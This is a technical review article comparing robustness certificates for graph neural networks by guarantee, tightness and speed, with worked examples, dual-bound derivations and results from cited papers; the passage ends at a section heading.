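# Robustness certificates for graph neural networks compared by guarantee, tightness and speed

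## What a certificate promises, and how two can be compared

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. The graph consists of nodes, edges that connect them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features might record which words occur in each paper. In a fraud detector, the nodes might be user accounts. Like other neural networks, GNNs can change their answer after a very small change to the input, and someone who profits from a wrong answer can search for such a change. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the answer. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first method for producing these certificates for a widely used type of GNN.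 Later methods use quite different mathematics. They also provide different guarantees, which makes them harder to compare.

### What the network computes

A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node gathers the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them into one vector, and mixes the result with its own. The usual name for this is message passing. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write a layer as

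$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\} + b^{(k)}\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, starting from its features at $k=0$, and $N(v)$ is the set of nodes with an edge into $v$. Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $b$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The aggregation "aggr" can be a sum, a mean or a maximum, taken coordinate by coordinate, and the choice affects how much an attacker can change by deleting a neighbour. Deletion removes the neighbour's whole contribution from a sum. It leaves a mean unchanged if that contribution equals the mean, and it changes a maximum only if that neighbour alone held the largest value in some coordinate.

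Most of the early certificates concern one particular design, the graph convolutional network or GCN. Its layer, in Zügner and Günnemann's notation, is

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\big(\hat A\, H^{(l-1)} W^{(l-1)} + b^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad \hat A = D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}.$$

The rows of $H$ are the node vectors, and $\sigma$ is ReLU in every layer but the last. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and the identity matrix $I$ connects every node to itself. The matrix $D$ is diagonal, and its entry $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, counting $i$ itself. An edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ therefore has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. This normalisation complicates certification because deleting one edge lowers $d_i$ and $d_j$, which changes the weight of every other edge at those two nodes.

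The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In node classification, it predicts a class for single nodes of a large graph, for instance to flag a fraudulent account. In graph classification, it pools the vectors of all the nodes and then labels the whole graph, for instance as a molecule with or without some biochemical property. A node's prediction after two rounds of message passing depends only on nodes at most two steps away, so a certifier can ignore the rest of the graph if the attacker can only change features or delete edges. If the attacker can also add edges, distant nodes can become neighbours, so *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restricts its node-classification tests to deletions.

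### What the attacker may do

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, sort the possible changes into modified features, added or deleted edges, and injected fake nodes. In their examples, a fraudster fakes connections to customers with good credit, and a spammer creates followers to spread a false story. Features can be just as easy to change. One feature in a dataset of Amazon users is the length of the username, and when Liu and colleagues let that feature alone vary between 1 and 10, they found successful attacks on 29.1% of the nodes for a network with mean aggregation. All of these attacks target a network that has finished training; voting methods address attacks on the training data.

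A certificate needs a threat model, which is an exact description of the permitted changes. For edges, Liu and colleagues start from a set $F$ of fragile edges, the node pairs that the attacker may change. The attacker can delete edges in $F$ that exist and add ones that do not, with at most $\Delta$ changes in the whole graph (the global budget) and at most $\delta_v$ among the edges into node $v$ (the local budget). If $F$ contains exactly the existing edges, the attacker can only delete. For binary features, Zügner and Günnemann limit the attacker to $q$ flips at any one node and $Q$ flips in total.

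Two papers that both report "budget 5" may assume different attackers. An undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix $A$, so Hojny and colleagues allow $2Q$ changed entries in undirected graphs and $Q$ in directed ones. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, keep separate budgets for additions and deletions and set no limit per node, so their attacker is stronger than one with the same total budget and a per-node limit. The choice of $F$ matters too. In their tests of edge addition, Liu and colleagues include only a few sampled missing edges per node in $F$, and they describe their verifier as exact with respect to a given $F$. An edge outside the sample could still flip a prediction that the verifier has proved robust.

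In most applications, it is an open question how much freedom a real attacker has. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that attackers often cannot rewrite arbitrary edges, and that certified methods still cover only restricted attacks and modest budgets. A certificate still holds, though it is pessimistic, if its threat model is too generous to the attacker, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can do something the threat model leaves out.

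### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Testing a network's robustness by attacking it can be badly misleading. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) catalogued 49 published defences, selected seven before running any experiment, and designed an attack tailored to each. The defences' inventors had mostly relied on attacks that were not tailored in this way. All seven defences lost a large part of their reported robustness, and an ordinary GCN with no defence outperformed some of them. SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified approximation before classifying, did worst, with its accuracy falling to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

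A failed attack shows only that this attack found nothing, a point that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes about image classifiers. A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness. For example, if an attack flips a prediction with three changes, that prediction cannot withstand three. A certificate gives a lower bound. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes the two bounds as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides, and the true robustness is known when they meet.

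### The margin problem

Certification becomes a minimisation once it is phrased in terms of scores. Let $c^*$ be the class that the network predicts on the clean graph $G$, let $c$ be a rival class, and let $\mathcal{Q}(G)$ be the set of all graphs that the threat model allows. The worst-case margin is

$$m(c^*,c) = \min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{Q}(G)} \big[f_{c^*}(\tilde G) - f_c(\tilde G)\big].$$

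If the worst-case margin is positive for every rival class, no allowed graph changes the prediction. If some allowed graph gives a negative margin, that graph is an attack. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which Liu and colleagues count as not robust.

The minimum is hard to find because edges are either present or absent, which gives the attacker many discrete options, and because ReLU makes the scores a non-convex function of the input. For ordinary ReLU networks, the exact problem is NP-complete. Most methods therefore compute a number $L$ that is provably no greater than the minimum. They get it from a relaxation, an easier problem in which an imaginary attacker can do everything the real one can and more. The real attacker cannot do more damage than the imaginary one, so $L > 0$ for every rival proves robustness.

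When $L$ is zero or negative, nothing follows yet. The relaxed attacker may have used a move that no real attacker has. The natural next step is to take a promising real perturbation, run the actual network on it and record the margin $U$, which lies at or above the minimum. A negative $U$ for any rival settles the matter the other way. So there are three outcomes:

- **Robust:** $L > 0$ for every rival class.
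- **Not robust:** a concrete allowed graph changes the prediction.
- **Undecided:** the lower bound is too weak and the search for an attack has turned up nothing.

Zügner and Günnemann used both halves of this test on GCNs for three citation graphs, and at most 30% of the nodes stayed undecided at any budget they tried. An exact method can in principle decide every case, but in practice it runs under a time limit. Liu and colleagues stopped each task after 300 seconds, and a task that reaches the limit remains undecided, just as it does when a relaxation fails to settle it.

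### The three-neighbour example

A very small network makes it possible to check every method by hand. A target node has three incoming neighbours, each with a single feature equal to 1. The target contributes nothing of its own. The network has one layer with sum aggregation and two hidden units, with weights 2 and 1. If $n$ of the three edges are present, the hidden values are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2n), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(n).$$

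The predicted class has the score $h_1$ and its only rival has the score $h_2 + 0.5$, so the margin is $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 = n - 0.5$. All three edges are fragile and the attacker can only delete edges, so there are eight possible graphs.

| Edges deleted | Ways to choose them | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

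The prediction stays the same after any two deletions but changes if all three edges are deleted. Its true radius, the largest budget it can withstand, is therefore 2, and a sound method can report 2 or less. Since every fragile edge ends at the target, the local and global budgets limit the same deletions, and the smaller budget applies.

Setting a neighbour's feature to 0 has the same effect as deleting its edge, because either change lowers the sum by 1. Certificates for features and certificates for edges can therefore run on the same example. This equivalence would fail if the model used a mean instead of a sum. With the same weights, the margin would be the mean minus 0.5. Deleting two neighbours would leave the mean at 1 and the prediction unchanged, while setting two features to 0 would lower the mean to one third and flip the prediction. The radius would still be 2 for deletions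 but only 1 for features.

### Guarantee

Certificates differ in whether they can fail by chance. A deterministic certificate never labels a prediction robust when an allowed change could alter it, provided the arithmetic is exact. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which rounding errors made supposedly exact verifiers unsound, in a way that an adversary could exploit. A probabilistic certificate relies on random samples and may wrongly label a prediction robust with a probability of at most $\alpha$, a small number that the user fixes beforehand.

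Certificates also differ in which model they cover. Relaxations and exact solvers analyze the given network without changing it. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the original network, called the base classifier, on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. The certificate covers this new classifier, not the base classifier on its own. Voting methods also replace the original model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains many networks on separate parts of the data and certifies their majority vote. Its certificate is deterministic, so a guarantee for a replacement model need not be probabilistic. Robust training is a milder intervention that changes the network's weights but not its architecture, and the certificate covers the network that people will use.

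A certificate for a replacement model is useful to someone already running a GNN only if they are willing to switch, and then the replacement's accuracy matters too. The certified ratio, the share of predictions proved robust, can be very misleading here because a classifier that gave every node the same label would score 100%. Gosch and colleagues instead report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and provably robust. They also add a baseline that deserves wider use, a plain neural network that uses only node features. This network is robust to any change of edges, so a certificate against edge changes adds nothing if its certified accuracy is below the network's accuracy.

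### Tightness

For a given model, a bound is tight if it is close to the true worst case. In the three-neighbour example with a budget of 2, the true minimum margin is 0.5. A bound of 0.1 would be loose but would certify the prediction just as well as an exact one, while a bound of −0.1, only slightly looser, would fail to certify it. Looseness matters only when it pushes the bound to zero or below, so certified radii and certified ratios are better measures of a method than the raw gap.

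The gap is still worth measuring when an attack is available for comparison. Zügner and Günnemann compared their lower bound with the margin under the perturbation that their method constructs. When they fully optimised the bound, the difference was zero for most nodes, which means the bound was the exact minimum for those nodes. Relaxations can be looser. For image classifiers, Li and colleagues report that the tightest method that relaxes each ReLU separately certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification does. A method can also produce a loose final bound even if each step is exact. For example, it may find the true lowest value of one hidden unit and the true highest value of another, but if no single graph produces both, the margin it computes from them is lower than any attacker could reach.

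Papers on randomized smoothing use "tight" in another sense. Smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box and uses only how often it returns each class on the randomised inputs. Many different classifiers could return the predicted class 90% of the time, some of them much more fragile than others, and the certificate has to hold for the most fragile. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) states this requirement explicitly. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius for Gaussian noise is the best possible given only the class probabilities, because for any perturbation beyond it, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make the smoothed prediction change.

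That theorem provides little information about any particular base classifier. If the classifier is linear, the certified radius equals the true radius of the smoothed classifier, as Cohen and colleagues also show, but for other networks the true radius may be much larger. The best possible radius also depends on what information a method uses. The certificates in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) use the structure of the graph as well as the class probabilities, which can make a larger radius provable. A tight smoothing certificate can therefore be further from its model's true worst case than a loose relaxation is from its own model's. Li and colleagues rank the tightness of methods for ordinary networks on one scale and of methods for smoothed networks on another, and mark the two scales as incomparable. Liu and colleagues likewise decline to compare their exact verifier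 directly with smoothing, because the guarantees differ.

### Speed

The simplest measure of speed is the time needed to certify one prediction. The default version of Zügner and Günnemann's certificate is among the fastest, because it skips the optimisation and takes about as long as running the network on the target's neighbourhood once per class. Exact search is slower, but not always too slow to use. With up to two deletions and sum aggregation, Liu and colleagues solved every task on the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer within 40 and 120 seconds respectively, using one processor core per task. For smoothing, the time grows in proportion to the number of random samples, since each one requires a run of the base classifier.

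The running time at one small budget is a poor guide to the running time at the next. Enumeration handled the three-neighbour example because it has only eight graphs. With 100 fragile edges and a budget of five, there are about 79 million. Good solvers skip most of these, but Liu and colleagues still name as a practical limitation that the computation their method needs grows rapidly with the fragile set. Deeper networks are also harder to verify, because each further layer brings in another ring of neighbours. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) reports that its exact solver, RobLight, handles graph classification with four layers of message passing and can go deeper, while the competing solvers timed out on every example beyond four. In smoothing, the calculation that turns class probabilities into a certificate divides the possible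 inputs into regions. Bojchevski and colleagues made the number of regions depend only on the budget, not on the size of the graph.

Some methods do most of their computation before certifying any predictions. Gosch and colleagues train one network for each part of the data, up to 800 in their experiments, and can then certify each additional node just by counting votes. The average time per prediction therefore depends on how many predictions are certified. Robust training is also done only once, and it can make later verification easier. For image classifiers, Li and colleagues estimate that exact methods can handle roughly 10,000 neurons in ordinary networks and 100,000 in networks trained for certification. The same verifier will therefore look faster when tested on networks trained for certification than on ordinary ones.

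## Dual bounds for changed features and edges

The margin problem becomes much easier if every constraint is linear, because standard software can solve a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, even with many variables. Zügner and Günnemann turned the margin problem for a GCN into a linear program in 2019, and then found a way to avoid solving it. Their attacker can flip at most $q$ binary features at any one node and $Q$ in total, but cannot change edges. In a citation graph, this means adding or removing words in the target paper and the papers around it.

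### From a network to a linear program

For a GCN with one hidden layer, the method first cuts the graph down to the nodes within two steps of the target. Certification requires hidden values only for the target and its direct neighbours, and scores only for the target, so the matrices get smaller from one layer to the next.

Next, the method lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and the budget limits the total amount of change. An imaginary attacker can therefore flip two features halfway using the same budget as one full flip.

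That leaves the ReLUs. When the features vary, the input $x$ to a hidden unit varies too, between some lower bound $R$ and upper bound $S$. If $R$ is zero or more, the unit always outputs $x$, and if $S$ is zero or less, it always outputs 0. Both cases are linear. A unit with $R < 0 < S$ is undecided, and the method replaces it with three linear constraints on its output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(x-R)}{S-R}.$$

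The allowed outputs, plotted against $x$, fill a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU curve, and its top side is the straight line between the curve's endpoints. For an input between −1 and 1, the top side is $(x+1)/2$. At an input of 0, the real unit outputs 0, but the relaxed unit may output any value from 0 to 0.5.

This slack matters mainly for units that raise the rival's score. The relaxed attacker benefits from high outputs at those units, and the top side of the triangle lies above the true ReLU curve. Suppose the worst real attack leaves a margin of 0.4 and sets the input of one such unit, with weight 1, to 0. The relaxed attacker can add 0.5 to the rival's score at that same point, so the bound is −0.1 or lower and the certificate fails. For units that raise the predicted class's score, the attacker benefits from low outputs, and the lowest output in the triangle is the true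 ReLU value.

Half-flipped features can also loosen the bound. Zügner and Günnemann state as a theorem that they never do, because the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1. A small network provides a counterexample. It has a single node with one binary feature $x$ and two hidden units, with inputs $x-0.5$ and $0.5-x$, that both add to the margin. Whether $x$ is 0 or 1, one of the units outputs 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. At $x=0.5$ both units output 0, so the relaxed minimum is 0. The certificate is still sound, but it may miss some robust predictions.

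The slack in each triangle depends on $R$ and $S$, so the method needs tight bounds on the inputs. For the first hidden layer, it finds the tightest possible bounds. To get $S$ for one unit, it calculates how much each possible flip would raise the unit's input, keeps the $q$ largest increases at each neighbouring node, and adds the $Q$ largest of those to the unperturbed input. The same procedure with decreases gives $R$. For deeper layers, it calculates looser bounds from the minimum and maximum of each unit in the previous layer, taken separately.

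### Why a guess can be a proof

The three-neighbour example shows how to get a bound without solving the linear program. The attacker has a budget of two deletions, and $d_i$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of neighbour $i$ removed. At least one neighbour's worth of input always remains, so both ReLU inputs stay positive and neither unit is undecided. The relaxed problem is to minimise $2.5 - (d_1+d_2+d_3)$ subject to $d_1+d_2+d_3 \le 2$.

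Now drop the budget constraint, and instead charge the attacker a price $\rho \ge 0$ for each deletion above the budget, with a refund at the same rate for any unused budget. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$2.5 - \sum_i d_i + \rho\Big(\sum_i d_i - 2\Big) = 2.5 - 2\rho - (1-\rho)\sum_i d_i .$$

For any attack within the budget, the bracket on the left is zero or negative, so the new quantity is no greater than the real margin. Its minimum is therefore a valid lower bound whatever the price. The minimum is also easy to find. If $\rho$ is below 1, every deletion still pays off and the attacker removes all three neighbours. If it is above 1, the attacker removes none. This gives the dual function

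$$g(\rho) = 2.5 - 2\rho - 3\max(0,\,1-\rho).$$

At $\rho = 0$ deletions carry no penalty, and the bound is −0.5, which is too low to certify the prediction. At $\rho = 0.8$ the bound is $2.5 - 1.6 - 0.6 = 0.3$, which is enough to certify it. At $\rho = 1$ the bound reaches the true worst-case margin of 0.5. Raising $\rho$ further loosens the bound because the amount subtracted for unused budget grows, and at $\rho = 2$ the bound is −1.5.

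Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and by weak duality any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A certifier can therefore guess the dual variables, or stop optimising them early, without ever certifying a fragile prediction. The resulting bound may be too loose to certify some robust predictions.

For a whole GCN, the dual has a multiplier $\rho$ for the global budget, a multiplier $\eta_n$ for the local budget at each node $n$, and a slope $\Omega$ between 0 and 1 for each undecided ReLU. If a unit adds to the margin, the dual replaces the bent lower edge of the triangle with the straight line $h = \Omega x$, which never rises above the ReLU curve. If a unit subtracts from the margin, the dual uses the top side of the triangle. The whole network is then linear, and one backward pass from the scores to the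 features gives $\Delta_{nd}$, the amount by which flipping feature $d$ of node $n$ lowers this linear margin. Flips that would raise the margin count as zero.

Zügner and Günnemann also proved that, once the slopes are fixed, sorting is enough to find the best prices. Keep the $q$ most damaging flips at each node, and from those take the set $S_Q$ of the $Q$ most damaging overall. The bound is then

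$$g(\Omega) = \ell_\Omega(X) - \sum_{(n,d)\in S_Q} \Delta_{nd},$$

where $\ell_\Omega(X)$ is the linear margin for the unperturbed features. The best $\rho$ is the $Q$-th largest damage on the list. In the three-neighbour example every deletion does damage 1, so this rule gives $\rho = 1$ and the exact answer at once.

The sorted list also supplies the candidate attack that the certifier tries on the real network: the flips in $S_Q$ that do positive damage.

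### Skipping the optimisation

Only the slopes remain to choose. Since the bound is differentiable almost everywhere, ordinary gradient methods can improve them step by step. The faster option, which comes from earlier work on ordinary neural networks, sets each one to

$$\Omega = \frac{S}{S-R}.$$

This makes the lower line parallel to the top side of the triangle. A unit with inputs between −1 and 1 gets a slope of 0.5, and one with inputs between −1 and 3 gets 0.75. The rule works well for units that are nearly always active or nearly always inactive. Their slope is near 1 or 0, so the line follows the ReLU closely over most of the range.

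Zügner and Günnemann compared default and optimised slopes on three citation graphs, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, using GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units. Using the default slopes lowered the largest budget they could certify by an average of 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. They call the difference negligible, which is fair for Cora-ML and Citeseer, where the average certified budgets with default slopes were 16.4 and 6.8. On PubMed the average was only 5.8, so optimising the slopes would raise it by roughly 40%. This is a good reason to run the optimisation for borderline predictions on graphs like PubMed.

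Zügner and Günnemann give the running time in operations, not seconds. The method runs the network once per class and also computes $R$ and $S$ for the first hidden layer at every node, which takes time proportional to $h(ND + Eq)$ for $h$ hidden units, $N$ nodes, $D$ features and $E$ edges. For the whole Cora-ML graph, this second step takes roughly 280 million operations, a small computation for a graphics card. They still identify these bounds as the least efficient part of the method. In *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2020) compared this method with their own simpler, interval-based verifier and found theirs faster in tests that set the local and global budgets equal.

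### What the bounds proved about ordinary GCNs

The method found many nodes to be fragile. With $Q = 12$, it certified 54% of nodes on Cora-ML and found successful attacks on about a quarter. On Citeseer, it certified 17% and found attacks on two thirds. Twelve flips is a small change, since each paper has 2,879 possible words in Cora-ML and 3,703 in Citeseer.

The attacker is more restricted on PubMed than on the other two graphs. Zügner and Günnemann set the local budget to 1% of the number of features, which is about 28 flips per node on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. With a global budget of 12, an attacker can therefore make all 12 flips on one node in Cora-ML or Citeseer, but must spread them over at least three nodes in PubMed. Even so, the method certified only 15% of PubMed's nodes at that budget.

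Robust nodes tend to be surrounded by nodes of the same class. On Cora-ML, for nearly all the nodes that withstood 50 or more flips, the network assigned at least 80% of the neighbourhood to the same class as the node itself. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a node with few neighbours depends heavily on each one, while a node with many gives an attacker more places to make changes.

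### Training on the bound

The bound depends smoothly enough on the network's weights that a training procedure can push it upwards. The simplest version of this idea applies the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, to the worst-case margins instead of the ordinary scores. Zügner and Günnemann objected that this keeps rewarding the network for larger and larger worst-case margins, which leads to overconfidence. They proposed a hinge loss instead. For a node $t$ with class $y^*$, it is

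$$\sum_{k \ne y^*} \max\{0,\; M - g_k\},$$

where $g_k$ is the lower bound on the margin against class $k$, and $M$ is a target. The loss is zero once every bound reaches $M$, so there is no reward for going further. They add it to the ordinary cross-entropy on the real network, which keeps the predictions accurate.

Because the loss needs no large margin, it can also be used on unlabelled nodes, with the network's own prediction as the label. This matters because 90% of the nodes had no label. The target margin was $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2, for labelled nodes and $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4, for unlabelled nodes. The lower target was meant to keep the network from becoming too sure of predictions that may be wrong. The networks below were trained against an attacker with $Q = 12$.

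| Graph | Training | Average certified budget | Certified at $Q=12$ | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 16.4 | 54% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust | 35.6 | 91% | 83% |
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 6.8 | 17% | 67% |
| Citeseer | Robust | 18.5 | 76% | 68% |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 5.8 | 15% | 86% |
| PubMed | Robust | 47.6 | 63% | 86% |

Robustness increased greatly, and accuracy on unlabelled nodes did not fall. On PubMed, accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%, which Zügner and Günnemann interpret as a sign of less overfitting. Their claim that an attack with up to 12 flips cannot harm the robust Citeseer model is too strong, because 24% of its nodes still had no certificate at that budget.

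The number of certified nodes can rise because the network has become harder to attack or because training has moved its weights to a place where the relaxation is tight. At least part of the gain came from greater robustness, because some nodes with a known successful attack under ordinary training became provably robust.

The choice of loss affected which nodes benefited. Cross-entropy on the worst-case margins gave a slightly higher average certified budget on all three graphs (38.6 on Cora-ML, for example). But at $Q=12$ it certified only 77% of Cora-ML's nodes, compared with 91% for the hinge loss with unlabelled nodes. This fits the design of the hinge loss, which is zero for nodes that have reached their target, so training concentrates on the rest. Training against a stronger attacker only slightly reduced accuracy on new nodes. On Citeseer, raising the training budget from 12 to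 48 lowered test accuracy from 68% to 66%, though training accuracy dropped from 99% to 87%. Each network was the most robust of those tested at the budget it had trained for.

### Why edges are harder

When only features change, the matrix $\hat A$ is fixed, and each layer is linear apart from its ReLUs. If the attacker changes edges, $\hat A$ is unknown. The first layer multiplies it by known features, so that layer is still linear apart from its ReLUs. The second layer multiplies $\hat A$ by hidden values that depend on $\hat A$. This product of two unknowns makes the problem bilinear and not convex.

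A chain of two edges shows the trouble. Suppose a message with value 1 travels from a distant node to a neighbour of the target and then to the target, along edges with weights $a$ and $b$. The target receives $ab$. If the weights can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the tightest linear constraints on the product $w = ab$ are

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1) \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

At $a = b = 0.5$ the true product is 0.25, but the constraints allow any value from 0 to 0.5. A real GCN has one such product for each edge and hidden unit in the second layer, and the slack adds up.

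Degree normalisation makes the problem harder. The edge weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ is not a convex function of the edges, so letting each edge vary between 0 and 1 does not help much. In *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) avoided this difficulty by optimising over the entries of the normalised matrix directly. They used the attacker's budgets to work out which values those entries can take. For example, if an attacker deletes at most $q$ edges at each node, the degree of node $i$ cannot fall below $d_i - q$, so no entry can exceed $1/\sqrt{(d_i-q)(d_j-q)}$ when $d_i$ and $d_j$ are both larger than $q$. They also derived constraints on each row and on the matrix as a whole.

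The certificate covers only edge deletions, but it is meant for graphs to which an attacker may already have added edges, up to $Q$ in total and at most $q$ at any node. The clean graph is then one of the graphs that can be reached by deleting edges within these limits. If no such deletion changes the prediction, the added edges did not change it either, even though nobody knows which edges they were. The certificate does not cover edges added to the present graph later.

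For the products, they used branch and bound, which splits the range of a variable into pieces, bounds each piece with a linear program, and splits again where the bounds are too loose. In the chain example, splitting the range of $a$ at 0.5 removes all the slack at the troublesome point, because the linear constraints on either half allow only $w = 0.25$ there. The search refines a lower and an upper bound on the minimum. Finding the minimum exactly may take infinitely many steps, but certification needs only its sign. A positive lower bound proves robustness, while a negative upper bound ends the search without a decision, because the relaxed problem admits normalised matrices and hidden values that no real graph produces. The exact mixed-integer methods avoid this by keeping each edge either present or absent.

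On Cora-ML, about 80% of the searches ended within 50 steps, each of which requires solving a linear program. The method therefore needs far more computation than the feature certificate with default slopes, which solves none. But its bounds are tighter than those of a standard linear relaxation, and Zügner and Günnemann certified up to twice as many nodes with it. They tested budgets from 1 local and 1 global up to 5 local and 10 global, and reported that a single edge change can alter the predicted label for up to 11% of nodes.

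They also compared ways of training a network to withstand edge changes. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked graphs, did not seem to help. Only their own 2019 procedure consistently raised the share of provably robust nodes, even though it trains against changed features, not changed edges. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later set out to identify and overcome fundamental limitations in the failed attempts at adversarial training against edge changes.

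### Whole graphs and one round of messages

The products disappear if the network passes messages only once. Jin, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, built their certificate mainly for this case. They classify whole graphs, so they cannot cut out a small neighbourhood, and their attacker can both add and delete edges. They also use a slightly different GCN, which divides each node's sum by that node's own degree instead of using $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. They report that this makes no significant difference to performance, and it simplifies certification a great deal. Row $i$ of the matrix $A$, which lists the neighbours of node $i$, now affects only node $i$'s hidden vector. With average pooling, the margin is a sum of separate terms,

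$$F(A) = \sum_i f_i(A_i),$$

where $A_i$ is row $i$.

If edges have a direction, the rows are independent except for the shared global budget. For each node, the method finds $a_i(k)$, the lowest value of its term after exactly $k$ changes to its row. It then distributes the budget by dynamic programming, adding one node at a time. If $s_i(j)$ is the lowest total for the first $i$ nodes with $j$ changes among them, then

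$$s_i(j) = \min_k \big\{ s_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k) \big\}.$$

This gives the exact worst case. In an undirected graph, however, the edge between $i$ and $j$ appears in both rows, and the two entries must agree. Jin and colleagues treat this requirement as the three-neighbour example treated the budget. They drop it and charge for violations:

$$\min_{A = A^\top} F(A) \;\ge\; \max_\Lambda \min_A \big\{ F(A) + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Lambda^\top (A - A^\top)\big) \big\}.$$

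All these minimisations also satisfy the edge budgets. The matrix $\Lambda$ contains a multiplier for each pair of nodes. The added term is zero for a symmetric $A$, so any $\Lambda$ gives a valid lower bound. With $\Lambda$ fixed, the problem again splits into rows, which the dynamic program solves. The method then adjusts the multipliers wherever the solution has an edge in one direction but not the other, and repeats.

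With a linear activation in place of ReLU, $a_i(k)$ can be found by sorting. With ReLU, finding it may mean trying every combination of changed neighbours, and three changes in a graph of 284 nodes give about 3.7 million combinations per node. Jin and colleagues therefore relax the ReLUs. They use the top side of the triangle where a unit subtracts from the margin, and keep the true ReLU, which is already convex, where it adds to the margin. Dividing by the degree still makes the function non-convex, so they replace the function with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. They compute the envelope by searching over the possible degrees, since with the degree fixed, the division is by a constant and the rest of the problem is convex.

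In the paper's tests, keeping the true ReLU where possible certified clearly more graphs than using straight lines for both the upper and lower sides of the triangle, though it took slightly longer.

To measure tightness, they built an attack that alternates between finding the best row-by-row changes and finding the nearest symmetric graph. They tested it on Enzymes, a dataset of 600 protein graphs in six classes, with global budgets from 1 to 20 edges. With a linear activation, almost every graph was either provably robust or successfully attacked. With ReLU, fewer than 20% of the graphs were undecided. Penalizing asymmetry therefore barely loosened the bound on these graphs, and the remaining gap came from relaxing the ReLUs.

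| Dataset | Median nodes | Median edges | Linear activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 32 | 120 | 0.37 s | 1 s |
| DD | 284 | 716 | 7.3 s | 28 s |

The times are averages per graph and per rival class, at a global budget of 20. A full certificate for an Enzymes graph with ReLU therefore takes about five seconds, one second for each of the five rival classes. Running time depends mainly on the number of nodes rather than edges, because the attacker may add an edge between any two nodes. DD's graphs have about nine times as many nodes as those in Enzymes and take 20 to 28 times as long, somewhat less than the quadratic growth the theory predicts.

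The local budgets were quite restrictive. A node of degree $d_v$ could have at most $d_v - d_{\max} + s$ changed edges, or none if that number was negative, where $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph and $s$ was 2 or 3. Nodes with many neighbours got larger budgets, on the idea that it takes more changes to affect them. Even at $s=3$, the attacker could not change any edges of the roughly 40% of nodes in each graph with the fewest neighbours, and a fraudster or spammer may well prefer to work through accounts with few connections.

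### Later relaxations

Later work on changed features has mostly tried to tighten the bounds on the activation functions. *Graph Convolutional Network Robustness Verification Algorithm Based on Dual Approximation* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to S-shaped activations, which bend upwards in one part and downwards in another, so the ReLU triangle does not fit them. The "dual approximation" bounds the activations, and the worst-case margin comes from solving a linear program. An and colleagues report significantly higher verification accuracy than previous approaches. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation with Polyhedra Abstract Interpretation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) returns to flipped binary features in ReLU networks. Chen and colleagues use linear expressions to track how hidden values depend on the same inputs, and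 report both tighter bounds and shorter running times.

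## A polynomial-time certificate for PageRank-based networks

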